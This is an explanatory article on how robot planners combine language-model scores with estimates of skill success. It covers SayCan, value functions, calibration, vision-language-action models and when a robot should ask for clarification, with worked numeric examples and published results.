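# Grounding language-model plans in what a robot can do, and deciding when the robot should ask for help

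## Why a robot cannot simply follow a language model's plan

A language model is a computer program that estimates which word is likely to come next in a text. People have written a great deal about cooking, cleaning and tidying, and a model that has learned from this writing can often break a household request into sensible steps. Since 2022 roboticists have used this ability for planning. A person asks for something in ordinary words, the language model proposes steps, and other software moves the robot. However, a step that makes sense in writing may be wrong for a particular robot in a particular room.

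*Do As I Can, Not As I Say* (Ahn, Brohan and colleagues, 2022) describes a kitchen robot whose user has spilled a drink and asks for help. The robot can, for example, go to the table and pick up a sponge. A language model may reply that the user could try a vacuum cleaner. This would be acceptable advice from one person to another, but it does not help if the kitchen has no vacuum cleaner or the robot cannot operate one. Similarly, a model asked how a robot would bring someone an apple may answer that the robot could buy one at a nearby store.

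*Robots That Ask For Help* (Ren, Dixit and colleagues, 2023) describes the other case. A person tells a robot to place "the bowl" in the microwave, and the counter holds a plastic bowl and a metal one. The metal bowl could damage the microwave or start a fire, and the instruction doesn't specify which bowl the person means. A language model may still pick one and assign that choice a high probability.

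Any such system therefore has to determine whether a proposed step is useful for the request, whether this robot can do it here and now, and whether it is what the person meant. Answering one of these questions does not answer the others. A robot may be able to pick up an apple, but doing so does not help with a spill. In the bowl example, the robot can lift either bowl, but only the person can say which one they meant. SayCan, the method of Ahn and colleagues, combines a score for usefulness with a score for ability. Some robots asked for help long before language models, and KnowNo, the method of Ren and colleagues, sets a rule for when a robot should ask.

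### How a language model scores a step

Language models work on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each position the model gives every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next, and these probabilities add up to 1. The probability of a whole phrase follows by multiplication:

p(w₁, w₂, …, wₙ) = p(w₁) × p(w₂ | w₁) × … × p(wₙ | w₁, …, wₙ₋₁)

The vertical bar means "given". Suppose that, after the request about the spilled drink, a model gives "pick" a probability of 0.5, then "up" 0.9, "the" 0.9, and "sponge" 0.4. These figures are invented, and each word counts as one token. The probability of the phrase "pick up the sponge" is 0.5 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.4, or about 0.16.

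There are two ways to use these numbers. In ordinary text generation, the program chooses a likely token, adds it to the text and repeats. The result can be any sentence, including one about a vacuum cleaner. In scoring, an engineer supplies a fixed list of phrases and reads the probability that the model gives to each. A vacuum cleaner can come up only if it is on the list. Ahn and colleagues chose scoring because careful instructions and examples in the prompt (the text the model receives) did not fully restrict its output to what their robot could do.

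Scoring phrases by their probability tends to favor short ones, because the score is a product of word probabilities, none of which can exceed 1. If a model gives every word a probability of 0.8, a four-word phrase scores 0.41 and an eight-word phrase 0.17. Ren and colleagues found that sentence probabilities performed poorly for this reason, so they had the model choose among lettered options, where only one token's probability counts.

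The number a language model gives a phrase measures how well the phrase continues a text. A model that has learned only from text has never tried a step and observed the result, so a high-scoring phrase from the list may be a poor choice at that moment. "Find an apple" is a natural first step towards bringing someone an apple, but it is pointless if the robot is already holding one. Many current planners are vision-language models, which take in images as well as text and may well detect the apple in the robot's hand. But a picture alone may not show whether the hand can pick up an apple from a given position.

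### Skills, policies and value functions

The fixed list of phrases usually describes a skill library. A skill is a short behaviour that the robot already has, with a text label such as "pick up the sponge", and the language model works only with the labels. Ahn and colleagues drew up 551 skills for a kitchen robot, covering 17 objects and grouped into seven families, including picking things up, placing them, opening and closing drawers, and driving to a location.

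Each label corresponds to a policy, a rule that takes what the robot currently senses and returns its next movement. For the kitchen robot, that could mean shifting or turning the hand, opening or closing the gripper, moving the wheeled base, or ending the skill. A robot can learn a policy by imitating human demonstrations or through reinforcement learning, in which it tries things out and receives a numerical reward that measures how well it did. The survey *Physical AI* (2026) distinguishes policies, which select actions, from planners, which select skills, propose subgoals or compare alternatives. In the spilled-drink case, the language model is the planner.

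A value function estimates how much reward the robot can expect from its present state onwards if it follows a given policy. In symbols,

V(s) = E[r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …]

where s is the state, r₀, r₁ and so on are the rewards at successive moments, E stands for the average over everything that might happen, and γ is a discount factor between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. Now let the reward be 1 if the skill ends in success and 0 in every other case, and set γ to 1, so that nothing is discounted. If the skill succeeds with probability p, the expected reward is 1 × p + 0 × (1 − p), which is simply p. The value function for "pick up the apple" is then the chance that the robot will get hold of the apple if it starts now.

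With a discount factor of 0.99, a certain success fifty moves away has a value of only about 0.61, so the value no longer equals the chance of success. The value also depends on how success is defined. In the work of Ahn and colleagues, three people watched a video of each attempt, and the robot received the reward if at least two of them agreed that it had performed the skill named in the label. The value function therefore learned to predict people's judgment of the outcome. As one would hope, the skills for picking up a drinks can and an apple had high values when both were in front of the robot, and no picking skill had a high value in an empty space.

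Roboticists call this kind of estimate an affordance. The American psychologist James Gibson coined the noun for what the environment offers an animal, "either for good or ill", as he explains in *The Theory of Affordances*, a chapter published in 1979. These possibilities depend on the animal's body. A flat, rigid surface affords sitting if it is at knee height, which is lower for a child than for an adult, and a hand can grasp a five-inch cube but not a ten-inch one. Gibson also held that animals perceive affordances directly, a part of the theory that robotics has mostly dropped. The review *Building Affordance Relations for Robotic Agents* (2021) finds that roboticists generally use the word for a relation between an object, an action that is feasible with it, and the effect of that action. The dependence on the body still matters. Datasets in which people mark the usable parts of objects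 record what a human could do, and according to *Cross-Embodiment Affordance Transfer for Robotic Manipulation* (2026), a robot with a different shape or strength may be unable to use the same parts. *Affordances Enable Partial World Modeling with LLMs* (Khetarpal, Comanici and colleagues, 2026) defines affordances as pairs of a state and an action that are likely to bring about the intended result. By this definition, "pick up the block" is an affordance when the robot's hand is right next to the block, but not when the hand is across the room. In what follows, an affordance is the estimated probability that a skill succeeds if the robot starts it now.

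### What it means for confidence to be calibrated

The language model's scores and the value function's estimates are both probabilities, but they may not be accurate. Confidence is calibrated if it matches how often things turn out right, so about 80% of the cases to which a system gives 80% should turn out right. Checking this requires many cases. If a value function gives 0.8 to each of 200 attempts at grasping a cup, about 160 should succeed. If only 110 do, the function is overconfident, and a planner that relies on it will choose grasps it should have avoided.

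A calibrated model may still not know the answer. Suppose that, in kitchens like the one above, half of the people who say "the bowl" mean the plastic one and half mean the metal one. A model that gives each bowl a probability of 0.5 is perfectly calibrated but cannot tell which bowl this person means. An even split is arguably the best output available, because it signals that the robot should ask. If the model instead gives the metal bowl 0.95, the robot has no such signal. Ren and colleagues regard language models' tendency to produce plausible but incorrect output with high confidence as one of the major obstacles to using them as planners.

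Ren and colleagues also use "calibrated confidence" in their own sense, to mean that the robot asks for enough help to succeed at a rate the user chooses, such as in 85% of new situations. This is a property of the robot and its human helper together, and it can hold even if the model's raw scores are poorly calibrated. A robot that asked about everything could meet this requirement if its helper always answered correctly, so Ren and colleagues also aim to keep the amount of help as small as possible.

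### Two ways of building the robot

Robots that follow spoken or written requests now come in two main designs. In one, a general model calls skills, much as the kitchen robot's planner did, but the skills are more flexible. *Gemini 4 Argon for Robotics* (Rao, 2026) gives an example from Google in which a model must use a simple robot arm to set a fallen mug upright and put a crumpled napkin inside it. The model receives pictures from a camera on the arm's wrist and a list of functions such as look_at, grasp and place, and it fills in the coordinates itself. If a grasp fails, it is instructed to look again and try to recover. This planner can adjust a skill to the scene, which a fixed label does not allow, but it still depends on the functions an engineer has provided.

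The alternative is a vision-language-action model, or VLA, a single network that turns camera images and an instruction directly into robot movements. *Vision-Language-Action Models* (Kadam and Parsa, 2026) explains that developers start with a vision-language model trained on web data and train it further on robot data until it produces actions. A VLA typically takes one or more camera images, the instruction and readings of the robot's own position, and often outputs a short run of future movements. The first VLA was RT-2, from 2023. *Gemini Robotics 2.5* (Parada, November 2026) presented Google DeepMind's most capable VLA so far.

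The designs differ in what a person can inspect. Planning over ready-made skills makes the high-level decisions easy to read, as *Explicit Language Memory for Long-Horizon Planning in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) notes, but somebody has to define the skills and connect them to the planner. A VLA doesn't need predefined skills, but it also need not list the possible readings of an instruction or estimate its chance of success. Given two bowls, it may simply reach for one, and its movement would look confident whether or not the instruction was clear.

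All three questions therefore also apply to a VLA, even if the network has no separate part for each one. On the question of ability, Kadam and Parsa review evidence that some VLAs with near-perfect benchmark scores fail after small changes to the scene. A high average score is thus weak evidence that the robot can do a particular task in a particular room.

*What Matters in Orchestrating Robot Policies* (Hu, Shridhar and colleagues, 2026) provides the most direct evidence on usefulness. It compared a VLA on its own with the same VLA under a planner that gave it one short command at a time. The experiments used a simulated two-armed robot at a table, with 200 trials on each of 15 tasks. Some tasks were about as long as the VLA's training examples, some required several steps in a row, and some had indirect instructions, such as to put "the object you pour coffee in" on a plate.

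| System | Short tasks | Long tasks | Indirect instructions |
|---|---|---|---|
| VLA alone | 70% | 25% | 51% |
| VLA with a simple planner | 70% | 41% | 66% |
| VLA with the best planner design | 78% | 67% | 81% |

The simple planner made no difference on short tasks, where there is little to plan, but helped considerably on tasks where the system had to work out the next step. The best design used information from the simulator about which objects were touching. A version without that information, running on a real robot, still put 12 of 15 fruits on the correct plates, compared with 3 for the VLA alone.

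A planner does not make up for a VLA that cannot carry out its commands. In a separate set of simulated tasks, Hu and colleagues trained a VLA further on a single instruction. It became less responsive to other wordings, and the success rate of the whole system fell from 73% to 32%. They think a good planner should learn from experience which commands its VLA can carry out and issue only those. The vacuum-cleaner example showed the same problem with a skill library.

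Better VLAs may make the separate planner unnecessary. Hu and colleagues accept that a perfect VLA would have almost no use for one, but they think VLAs are more likely to become reliable at short commands first. Even a perfect VLA could not tell from the scene which bowl a person had in mind. Developers have begun to test how models handle such ambiguity. In July 2026 Google released a planning model that can call VLAs and navigation software as tools. *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2* (Hansen and Xu, 2026) announced a benchmark with it, ASIMOV-Agentic, which tests, among other things, whether a model can judge physical feasibility and ask a person for clarification. The Robot Report adds that the benchmark also measures whether the model refuses unsafe calls to its tools.

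## Scoring each skill by usefulness and by chance of success

SayCan chooses one skill at a time. It scores each skill in its library by multiplying the skill's usefulness, which is the probability a language model gives to its label as the next step, by its affordance, which is the estimated chance that it will succeed. The robot then runs the skill with the highest score. The score doesn't account for ambiguity in the request. SayCan runs the top skill even if another comes close, so it never asks, for example, which bowl the person meant.

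### The procedure

The inputs are a written instruction, the robot's current state (mainly a camera image) and the list of skills. One entry on the list, "done", involves no movement and ends the plan. SayCan then repeats a short loop:

1. A language model receives a prompt with example plans, the instruction and the steps chosen so far. It gives each label on the list a probability of coming next.
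2. An affordance function estimates each skill's chance of success from the current state.
3. The program multiplies the two numbers for each skill.
4. The robot runs the skill with the highest product, and the program adds its label to the prompt.
5. The loop starts again from the new state, unless the chosen skill was "done".

As a formula,

score(skill) = p(skill succeeds | state) × p(label | instruction, earlier steps)

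Ahn and colleagues wrote the prompt as a conversation. A person asks, "How would you bring me a coke can?", and the robot's answer begins "I would: 1." The model scores every label as a possible continuation of that text. Once the robot has found the can, the answer reads "1. find a coke can, 2." and the model scores all the labels again.

In this basic version, the language model receives only text, and information about the room affects the choice of skill only through the affordances. The program adds each skill's label to the prompt whether or not the skill worked. If the robot drops the sponge, the prompt still lists "pick up the sponge" as a completed step. Later systems report failures to the language model.

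The following numbers are invented. A person has spilled a drink and asks for help. The robot has only four skills, and no sponge is in view. The usefulness scores are rescaled to add up to 1 across the four skills. This does not affect which skill has the highest product of usefulness and chance of success.

| Skill | Usefulness | Affordance | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| pick up the sponge | 0.50 | 0 | 0 |
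| find a sponge | 0.35 | 0.95 | 0.333 |
| go to the trash can | 0.10 | 0.97 | 0.097 |
| done | 0.05 | 0.1 | 0.005 |

If it relied on the language model's scores alone, the robot would try to pick up a sponge that is not there. Because that skill has an affordance of zero, the robot chooses "find a sponge" instead. Ahn and colleagues show the same thing in a real run, where the language model scored "pick up the sponge" highest and the affordances shifted the choice to "find a sponge".

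The robot drives to the sponge, and the prompt now includes "1. find a sponge". In the second round the scores might be:

| Skill | Usefulness | Affordance | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| pick up the sponge | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.765 |
| find a sponge | 0.05 | 0 | 0 |
| go to the trash can | 0.05 | 0.96 | 0.048 |
| done | 0.05 | 0.1 | 0.005 |

The affordance of "find a sponge" is now zero because the robot has already found one, and SayCan has a rule against repeating a completed skill. With a fifth skill, "bring it to you", the robot could deliver the sponge. Suppose "done" then has a usefulness of 0.90 and "go to the trash can" 0.06. Multiplying each by its affordance gives 0.090 and 0.058, so the plan ends, but the margin is much smaller than the one between the usefulness scores.

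Google Research's interactive demonstration, *PaLM-SayCan*, gives the scores from a similar run. Someone has spilled an orange soda and asks for something to clean it up. In the first round, "find a sponge" has a combined score of 1.00, "find an orange soda" has 0.14, and the other skills shown have 0.00. The robot then picks up the sponge, brings it over, puts it down and finishes, and the winning skill scores 1.00 each time. These scores are evidently relative to the best option in each round, because SayCan gives "done" an affordance of 0.1, so the product of its usefulness and affordance could never reach 1. The scores therefore show how far ahead the winner was, but the best skill would score 1.00 even if every option were poor.

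### Why the two numbers are multiplied

Consider the probability that running a skill makes progress on the instruction. The skill either succeeds or fails, so

p(progress) = p(success) × p(progress | success) + p(failure) × p(progress | failure)

Ahn and colleagues assume that a failed skill makes no progress, which removes the second term. They also assume that a successful skill makes progress with the probability the language model gives its label. This leaves p(success) × p(label | instruction), the SayCan product. They claim only that the probability of progress is proportional to this product, which is enough to choose the best skill.

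The assumption about failure is sometimes too pessimistic, because a robot that stops half a meter short of the table has still got closer to it. It can also be too optimistic, since a failed grasp may leave the kitchen worse than before. Suppose a sponge and a glass of water would be equally useful and the robot has a 0.8 chance of picking up either one. SayCan gives them the same score, even though a dropped sponge only requires another attempt and a dropped glass leaves broken glass on the floor. To tell them apart, the robot would need an estimate of the damage a failure could do, which the formula doesn't include.

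The other assumption is that the usefulness score does not depend on the current state. A robot that already holds an apple can probably still carry out "find an apple", so the skill may score high on both usefulness and chance of success even though it is pointless. The rule against repeating completed skills partly fixes this, but it is not part of the formula.

Huang, Xia and colleagues (2023), in *Grounded Decoding*, derived a very similar product by another route. They asked which text w is most probable given both the instruction ℓ and the state s. If the instruction and the state provide no further information about each other once the right step is known, Bayes' rule gives

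p(w | s, ℓ) ∝ p(w | ℓ) × p(w | s) / p(w)

where ∝ means "is proportional to". Huang and colleagues also assume that the instruction and the state are independent to begin with, and that every text is equally probable before either is known. Independence is clearly wrong for a spill, since people mention spills because there is one. This does no harm to the ranking, because for a given scene and instruction the error multiplies every option by the same amount. The assumption of equal probability matters more. It is what allows them to drop p(w) and arrive at a simple product, but some labels are much more common in writing than others. Without the division by p(w), a common phrase has an advantage that has nothing to do with the task.

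### When a likely label is not a useful step

*Surface Form Competition* (Holtzman, West and colleagues, 2021) studies this problem in multiple-choice questions. One question asks what a person should use to submerge himself in water, and the only sensible option is "whirlpool bath". A language model may give most of its probability to "bathtub", a correct answer that is not on the list, leaving so little for "whirlpool bath" that another option, "puddle", can score higher. Similarly, when asked which North American country has the most people, GPT-3 chooses "USA" over "Canada", but it gives "Canada" the higher probability if the other option is written "U.S. of A."

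Each skill in the library also has one fixed wording. The language model divides probability between "put down the sponge," "place the sponge on the counter" and every other way of writing the same step, so a skill with many common paraphrases may score lower than its usefulness warrants.

Holtzman and colleagues' correction divides an answer's probability after the question by its probability after a neutral opening. For a robot, this would mean dividing a label's score by the score it gets when the prompt contains no instruction, which is roughly the p(w) in the formula above. In tests on two sets of science questions with the largest GPT-3 model, the correction raised accuracy from 33.2% to 58.0% on OpenBookQA but lowered it from 73.5% to 63.3% on the easier part of ARC. Because the correction can lower accuracy, an engineer would have to test it on the robot's own labels before relying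 on it.

*Increasing Probability Mass on Answer Choices Does Not Always Improve Accuracy* (2023) gives a condition under which competing wordings cannot change the top-ranked option. The total probability of all unlisted texts must be smaller than the gap between the top two options. Suppose a model gives 0.30 to "pick up the sponge", 0.21 to "find a sponge" and 0.05 to everything not on the list. Even if all 0.05 went to other wordings of "find a sponge", that skill would reach only 0.26. If the unlisted texts had 0.40, the order could be wrong. This condition covers only the language scores, and multiplying them by the affordances can narrow the gap.

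Example plans in the prompt help because they show the model the exact wording of the skill labels. Ahn and colleagues measured the effect of these examples on 50 instructions in a text-only simulator. The simulator supplied affordances consistent with the correct plan, so the experiment tested only the language model.

| Example plans in the prompt | Right steps, ignoring "done" | Right steps and a correct "done" |
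|---|---|---|
| 0 | 52% | 10% |
| 1 | 74% | 64% |
| 4 | 84% | 82% |
| 17 | 88% | 88% |

Without examples, the model could often find the right steps but rarely ended the plan. Four examples were almost as good as seventeen, and most of the remaining errors were in long tasks. Numbering the steps and putting each on its own line also improved the plans. If every example was about apples, the scores for apples became unreliable. Small errors in the labels, such as a misspelling or "a" in place of "an", also mattered because each word's probability depends on the words before it. Typing errors in the user's request did much less harm because the model does not score the request.

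### Where the affordance numbers come from

In principle, every affordance comes from a learned value function. In practice, Ahn and colleagues used a different rule for each family of skills:

| Skill family | Affordance | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Pick up an object | (v − 0.2) / (0.5 − 0.2), where v is the learned value | v = 0.35 gives 0.5 |
| Go to a place or find an object | (100 − d) / (100 − 0), where d is the distance in meters | 5 meters gives 0.95 |
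| Put down an object | 1.0 | always 1.0 |
| Done | 0.1 | always 0.1 |

If the result of either formula is below 0 the program uses 0, and if it is above 1 it uses 1.

The learned values for picking tended to stay near 0.2 when a grasp was impossible and near 0.5 when it succeeded, so Ahn and colleagues rescaled them, choosing 0.2 and 0.5 by trial as the new 0 and 1. A raw value of 0.47 becomes 0.90, the sponge's affordance in the second round of the example. Rescaling makes the values more useful for choosing a skill, but a value of 0.90 doesn't show that the robot succeeds in 90% of such grasps.

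The picking values also come from a different policy than the one that moves the arm. Ahn and colleagues trained the value functions by reinforcement learning in a simulator, with images altered to look more like the real kitchen. To move the arm, they used policies that imitate people, because these succeeded more often. A value can therefore be accurate for the simulated policy but wrong for the real arm. The imitation policies' training data included 68,000 demonstrations that operators recorded by steering ten robots over eleven months, and 12,000 successful attempts by the robots.

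For navigation, the formula uses distance rather than a count of successful trips. Ahn and colleagues assumed that the robot knew where objects were, so "find a sponge" meant driving to a stored location, even if the sponge was out of view. Within a kitchen, distances of a few meters give affordances between about 0.9 and 1, so the choice of the next place depends almost entirely on the language model's scores.

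Because putting things down has an affordance value of 1.0, the language model alone determines when the robot does it. Ahn and colleagues found that this was enough for the model to place "put down" only after "pick up". But if a grasp fails and the system doesn't notice, this affordance won't stop the robot from trying to put down an object it never held.

"Done" has an affordance of 0.1 so that the plan ends when no other skill is feasible. This value also acts as a threshold for stopping. If another skill has an affordance of 1, the robot chooses "done" only when the usefulness score for "done" is more than ten times as high. The robot gives the same signal whether it has finished or can do nothing, which may mislead the person who asked.

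These hand-set constants make it hard to read the product as a probability. The 0.333 for "find a sponge" in the first round combines a share of language probability with a number based on distance, so it does not mean that the robot has a one-in-three chance of making progress. SayCan can still rank skills well if the constants for the different skill families are in sensible proportion, but a rule such as "ask for help if the product is below 0.3" would have no clear meaning.

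Ahn and colleagues left drawer skills out of the main tests because they were not reliable enough, and tested them separately. The affordance was another simple rule, which treated all drawer skills as possible whenever the robot stood next to the drawer. In 21 trials, every plan was correct, but the robot completed only 33% of the tasks. It often failed to open the drawer wide enough or to close it completely. The rule could not account for these failures because it depended only on where the robot stood.

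### The tests of 2022

The main tests used 101 instructions, 15 objects and five locations. Ahn and colleagues ran them in a real office kitchen and in a mock kitchen modeled on it, where the robot had also learned its skills. The robot had a wheeled base and one arm with a two-fingered gripper. The language model was PaLM, a Google model with 540 billion parameters (numbers set during training). Three people judged whether each plan could fulfill the instruction (plan success) and, separately, whether the robot fulfilled it (task success). Each success required at least two of the three votes.

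In the mock kitchen, plan success was 84% and task success 74%. In the real kitchen they were 81% and 60%. When Ahn and colleagues used the language scores without affordances, plan success fell to 67%. The table gives the mock-kitchen results for each type of instruction.

| Type of instruction | Number | Plan success | Task success | Plan success without affordances |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One skill, in everyday words | 15 | 100% | 100% | 73% |
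| Unusual or general nouns ("bring me a fruit") | 15 | 67% | 47% | 53% |
| Unusual or general verbs ("restock the rice chips") | 15 | 100% | 93% | 87% |
| Steps spelled out | 15 | 93% | 87% | 93% |
| Dependent on the robot's state | 11 | 64% | 55% | 18% |
| Requests collected from the public and kitchen users | 15 | 87% | 87% | 67% |
| Long tasks | 15 | 73% | 47% | 67% |
| All | 101 | 84% | 74% | 67% |

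Affordances mattered most when the right plan depended on the robot's state. Several of these instructions used the same words, such as a request to put the coke can on the far counter, but started from different situations. The robot might be next to the person, at the table, or already at the far counter with the can in its hand, in which case it only has to put the can down. The language model receives the same text every time, so without affordances it must choose the same first step. In this small group of eleven instructions, planning succeeded on seven (64%) with affordances and two (18%) without.

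Affordances made no difference when the instruction already spelled out the steps. Across all 101 instructions, they raised the number of correct plans from 68 to 85.

In a more demanding comparison, Ahn and colleagues let PaLM write each step freely and then matched it to the skill label with the closest meaning. This reached 74%, better than choosing from the list by language scores alone. Restricting the model to a list therefore did not in itself improve its plans. SayCan beat free writing by ten instructions. The team also gave the whole instruction to the robot's imitation policy, with no planner, and it completed none of the 101 tasks. These policies had learned short commands, so the result is weak evidence about today's VLAs, which train on far broader data.

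Task success was lower than plan success because skills sometimes failed during a correct plan. The gap was widest for long tasks. If every skill works 95% of the time, a plan with eight skills succeeds about 66% of the time. The gap was also wider in the real kitchen. For instructions that spelled out the steps, plan success was 93% in both kitchens, but task success fell from 87% to 47% in the real one.

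*Towards Helpful Robots* (Ichter and Hausman, 2022) gives results for a second language model, FLAN, which had 137 billion parameters and was further trained to follow instructions.

| Language model | Plan success without affordances | Plan success with affordances | Task success with affordances |
|---|---|---|---|
| PaLM | 67% | 84% | 74% |
| FLAN | 38% | 70% | 61% |

Affordances added 32 percentage points for FLAN and 17 for PaLM. FLAN, the weaker model, made slightly better plans with affordances than PaLM did without them. Ichter and Hausman emphasize that a better language model improved the whole robot without any change to its skills. The smaller gain for PaLM suggests that affordances have less to correct when the language model is stronger, although two models are too few to establish a trend. Size alone does not explain the difference between FLAN and PaLM. In the free-writing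 test, a PaLM model with 62 billion parameters reached 72%, almost as much as the largest PaLM model, while FLAN reached 43%.

### Where the plans went wrong

Ahn and colleagues attributed 65% of the planning errors to the language model and 35% to the affordances. These shares are rough because only 16 plans failed in the mock kitchen. Affordance errors usually caused the failure when an instruction depended on the robot's state. A value function might, for instance, wrongly indicate that an object was within reach. The language model caused most failures on long tasks, usually by stopping too early, for example by choosing "done" after the robot had brought only one of two objects.

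The low affordance of "done" helps keep the robot from stopping too early. Suppose a person asks for two sodas and the robot has delivered one. If the model gives "done" 0.80 and "find a pepsi" 0.15, the products are 0.080 and about 0.14, and the robot continues. Ahn and colleagues show a real run in which the affordances kept the robot going after the first can. If the model gives 0.92 and 0.06, the products are 0.092 and about 0.057, and the robot stops with half the task done. Lowering the constant affordance of "done" to 0.01 would prevent this, but the robot in the sponge example would then drive to the trash can after it had finished. No single constant is right in every case, because the language scores vary so much from one round to the next.

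Another remedy is to decide in advance what the finished task looks like. *Text2Motion* (2023) describes a planner that uses a language model to predict the goal from the instruction, such as a certain object being on a certain shelf, and then searches for a plan that reaches it. With everything else held constant, this gave success rates 10% higher than scoring a stop skill at every step. Predicting the goal takes only one query to the model, and a person can inspect the goal before the robot moves. However, the goal must fit a set format, whereas a language model can score a stop skill for any instruction.

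SayCan also had difficulty with negation. When asked for a snack that isn't an apple, it might bring an apple. Ahn and colleagues regard this as a known weakness of the language models of the time. A plausible reason is that mentioning an apple makes the word more likely later in the text, even when the sentence excludes it. SayCan had similar trouble with requests that required knowledge about the objects, such as which drinks contain caffeine.

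For these cases, Ahn and colleagues added a stage in which the model first writes a short explanation of the request. Asked for a fruit-flavored drink without caffeine, the model wrote that it would bring the lime soda. The program added this sentence to the prompt and then scored the labels as before, which made "find a lime soda" an obvious continuation. Unlike the basic version, the new prompt also listed the kitchen's objects and locations. Ahn and colleagues give examples of successful runs but no success rate, so it is unclear how often the explanation was right.

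Huang and colleagues did measure a related method on the same kind of robot. Their language model also wrote an explanation first, but an object detector influenced its choice of words, so it tended to name things in view. When the instruction named the object, both this method and plain SayCan planned correctly 85% of the time. When the instruction didn't name the object, as in "bring me the fruit", SayCan planned correctly 33% of the time and the new method 58%. Task success rose from 25% to 44%. Much of SayCan's trouble with such requests may therefore have come from its language model's lack of information about the room, which the affordances supply only one skill at a time.

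### The cost of scoring every skill, and later planners

SayCan scores the whole list of skills in every round, so a longer list requires more computation. In a tabletop simulation, Huang and colleagues compared it with Grounded Decoding, which combines the language and affordance probabilities token by token as the model writes a step. SayCan succeeded in 64% of trials and the simplest form of Grounded Decoding in 50%, but SayCan processed about 114 times as many tokens. A version of Grounded Decoding that kept several partial sentences as candidates reached 60% with about four times the computation of the simplest form, still a small fraction of what SayCan used. *LLM-Planner* (2022) reports that SayCan needed 22 calls to the language model per household task, even with perfect information about the objects to shorten the list.

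Scoring fewer skills saves computation. *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026) describes a variant that first asks the language model for a handful of useful skills and calculates the product only for those. The handful must be large enough to include something the robot can do. In the first round of the sponge example, a shortlist of one would contain only "pick up the sponge", which is not yet feasible. A program can also reduce the computation for each skill. Because all the labels follow the same prompt, it can process the prompt once and reuse the result for each label. *SharedKV-BT* (2026) applies this to a planner in which a behavior tree, a branching chart of decisions, limits the options at each stage.

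Other planners replace the language score. *ConceptBot* (2025) prompts the model for the next action several times and counts how often each one comes up. This works with models whose token probabilities are unavailable, but an action that never comes up scores zero, however feasible it is. ConceptBot's affordance score uses the object detector's confidence and checks whether the object's outline would fit the gripper. *Distilling On-device Language Models for Robot Planning with Minimal Human Intervention* (2025) uses SayCan's tabletop tasks but has the model write the entire plan, ending in "done", without scoring each possible action.

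Planners can also score whole plans. In *Constraint-Aware Test-Time Scoring for LLM and VLM Candidate Selection* (2026), a vision-language model proposes 12 plans for each scene, and a program checks whether the robot's arm could carry out each plan and whether the plan puts fragile objects at risk. With InternVL3-38B, one of the models used, the baseline without this scoring already succeeded in every scene, so the checks could improve only the safety score, which rose from 0.87 to 0.93 because of a single scene. This fits the pattern of FLAN and PaLM, in which the affordances had less to correct when the planner was better.

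However, a capable language model can still leave out steps. *Design and Evaluation of LLM Chaining-Based Task Planning* (2026) tested planners on 100 commands for household robots from a RoboCup competition. When Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote a plan from a single prompt, the plan often passed the format check but lacked required intermediate steps. Splitting the planning over several prompts lengthened the average plan from 11.2 to 13.8 actions. An affordance check can catch a missing step if the robot can't do the next step without it, as when a plan goes straight to picking up a sponge that is in another room. It can't catch a plan that ends too soon if every step in it is feasible.

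None of these scoring methods gives the robot new skills, so tasks that require a skill outside the library remain unsupported, as *Physical AI* points out. Among the skills in the library, the choice is only as good as the affordance estimates, and in SayCan an engineer set several of those by hand as constants.

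## Estimating what the robot can do, now and several steps ahead

SayCan's formula uses each skill's chance of success, which similar planners also have to estimate. The estimate usually comes from a learned value function, an object detector, a geometric check of the planned movement, or a vision-language model's assessment of the scene.

Any of these estimates can be too high or too low. If an estimate is too high, the robot tries the skill and fails, and somebody notices. An estimate that is too low is harder to notice because the robot does something else and never tries the skill, so an engineer who reviews only failures will miss the error.

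### Four sources for the estimate

A learned value function comes closest to what the formula calls for, because it learns from the outcomes of attempts. Ahn and colleagues trained theirs by temporal-difference learning. After each movement, the training program shifts the value of that movement towards

r + γ × (value of the policy's next movement in the new state)

where r is the reward and γ the discount factor. At first only the last movement before a success gains value. Over many attempts, the value spreads back to earlier movements. This takes a great deal of practice, and someone has to judge whether each attempt succeeded. On the other hand, a single network can serve many skills if it receives the skill's label as an extra input.

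Agia, Migimatsu and colleagues (2022) warn in *STAP* that a value function can give misleadingly high values in situations that were missing from its training. The robot may then reach for an object at an angle it has never practiced, and reach for it again after failing because the scene looks the same.

Using an object detector takes much less work because it needs no practice attempts. The open-source version of SayCan, which works on a simulated table with blocks and bowls, treats a pick-and-place step as possible if the detector has found both the object and its destination. The same check would rule out using a vacuum cleaner in a kitchen that has none. But detecting an object doesn't establish that the arm can reach it, so the robot may stretch towards a sponge on a shelf that is too high. If the detector misses a sponge on the counter, the robot drives off to find one.

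A geometric check tests whether the robot's body fits and its arm can reach the object. In *HomeLoop* (2026), a simulated home for testing household robots, a path planner looks for a route wide enough for the robot. A second program then looks for a place to stand from which the hand can reach one of the object's grasp points, and calculates the joint angles. The check requires an accurate three-dimensional model of the robot and the room, and it usually returns yes or no instead of a probability. It also ignores weight, friction and drawers that stick. HomeLoop's robots follow their planned movements without simulated motor control, but a real arm can slip or drift. A depth error of a few centimeters can make the hand miss a cup. A check with wide safety margins can also reject a reach that would have worked.

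Asking a vision-language model takes the least preparation. The planner sends it an image and a question such as "Can the robot pick up the sponge from here?" and reads the answer, or the probability of the word "yes". The answer may reflect something that the other methods don't represent, such as a lid that the robot must remove first. However, every question requires a call to a large model. *Know Your Body* (Lou, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) points out that a general model can interpret a goal correctly without having learned how a given robot's movements produce the intended effect. Such a model would probably answer "yes" for steps that are easy for a human hand but hard for a two-fingered gripper. The probability of "yes" may also be poorly calibrated.

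### When the best step now spoils the next one

Even a perfect estimate for the next skill can lead to a bad plan. Agia and colleagues use the example of a block that lies beyond the arm's reach. The robot has an L-shaped hook with which it can pull the block closer, but where it grips the hook determines whether the hook will reach the block. With invented numbers:

| Where the robot grips the hook | Grip succeeds | Pull then succeeds | Both succeed |
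|---|---|---|---|
| Middle of the handle | 0.95 | 0.20 | 0.19 |
| End of the handle | 0.80 | 0.90 | 0.72 |

A greedy planner, which considers only the present step, grips the middle of the handle because that grip is more likely to work, but it then completes the task about one time in five. Gripping the end of the handle fails more often, but the whole task succeeds almost four times as often. SayCan is greedy in this sense because it compares skills only by their chance of success now, and each skill's policy chooses a grip without accounting for later steps.

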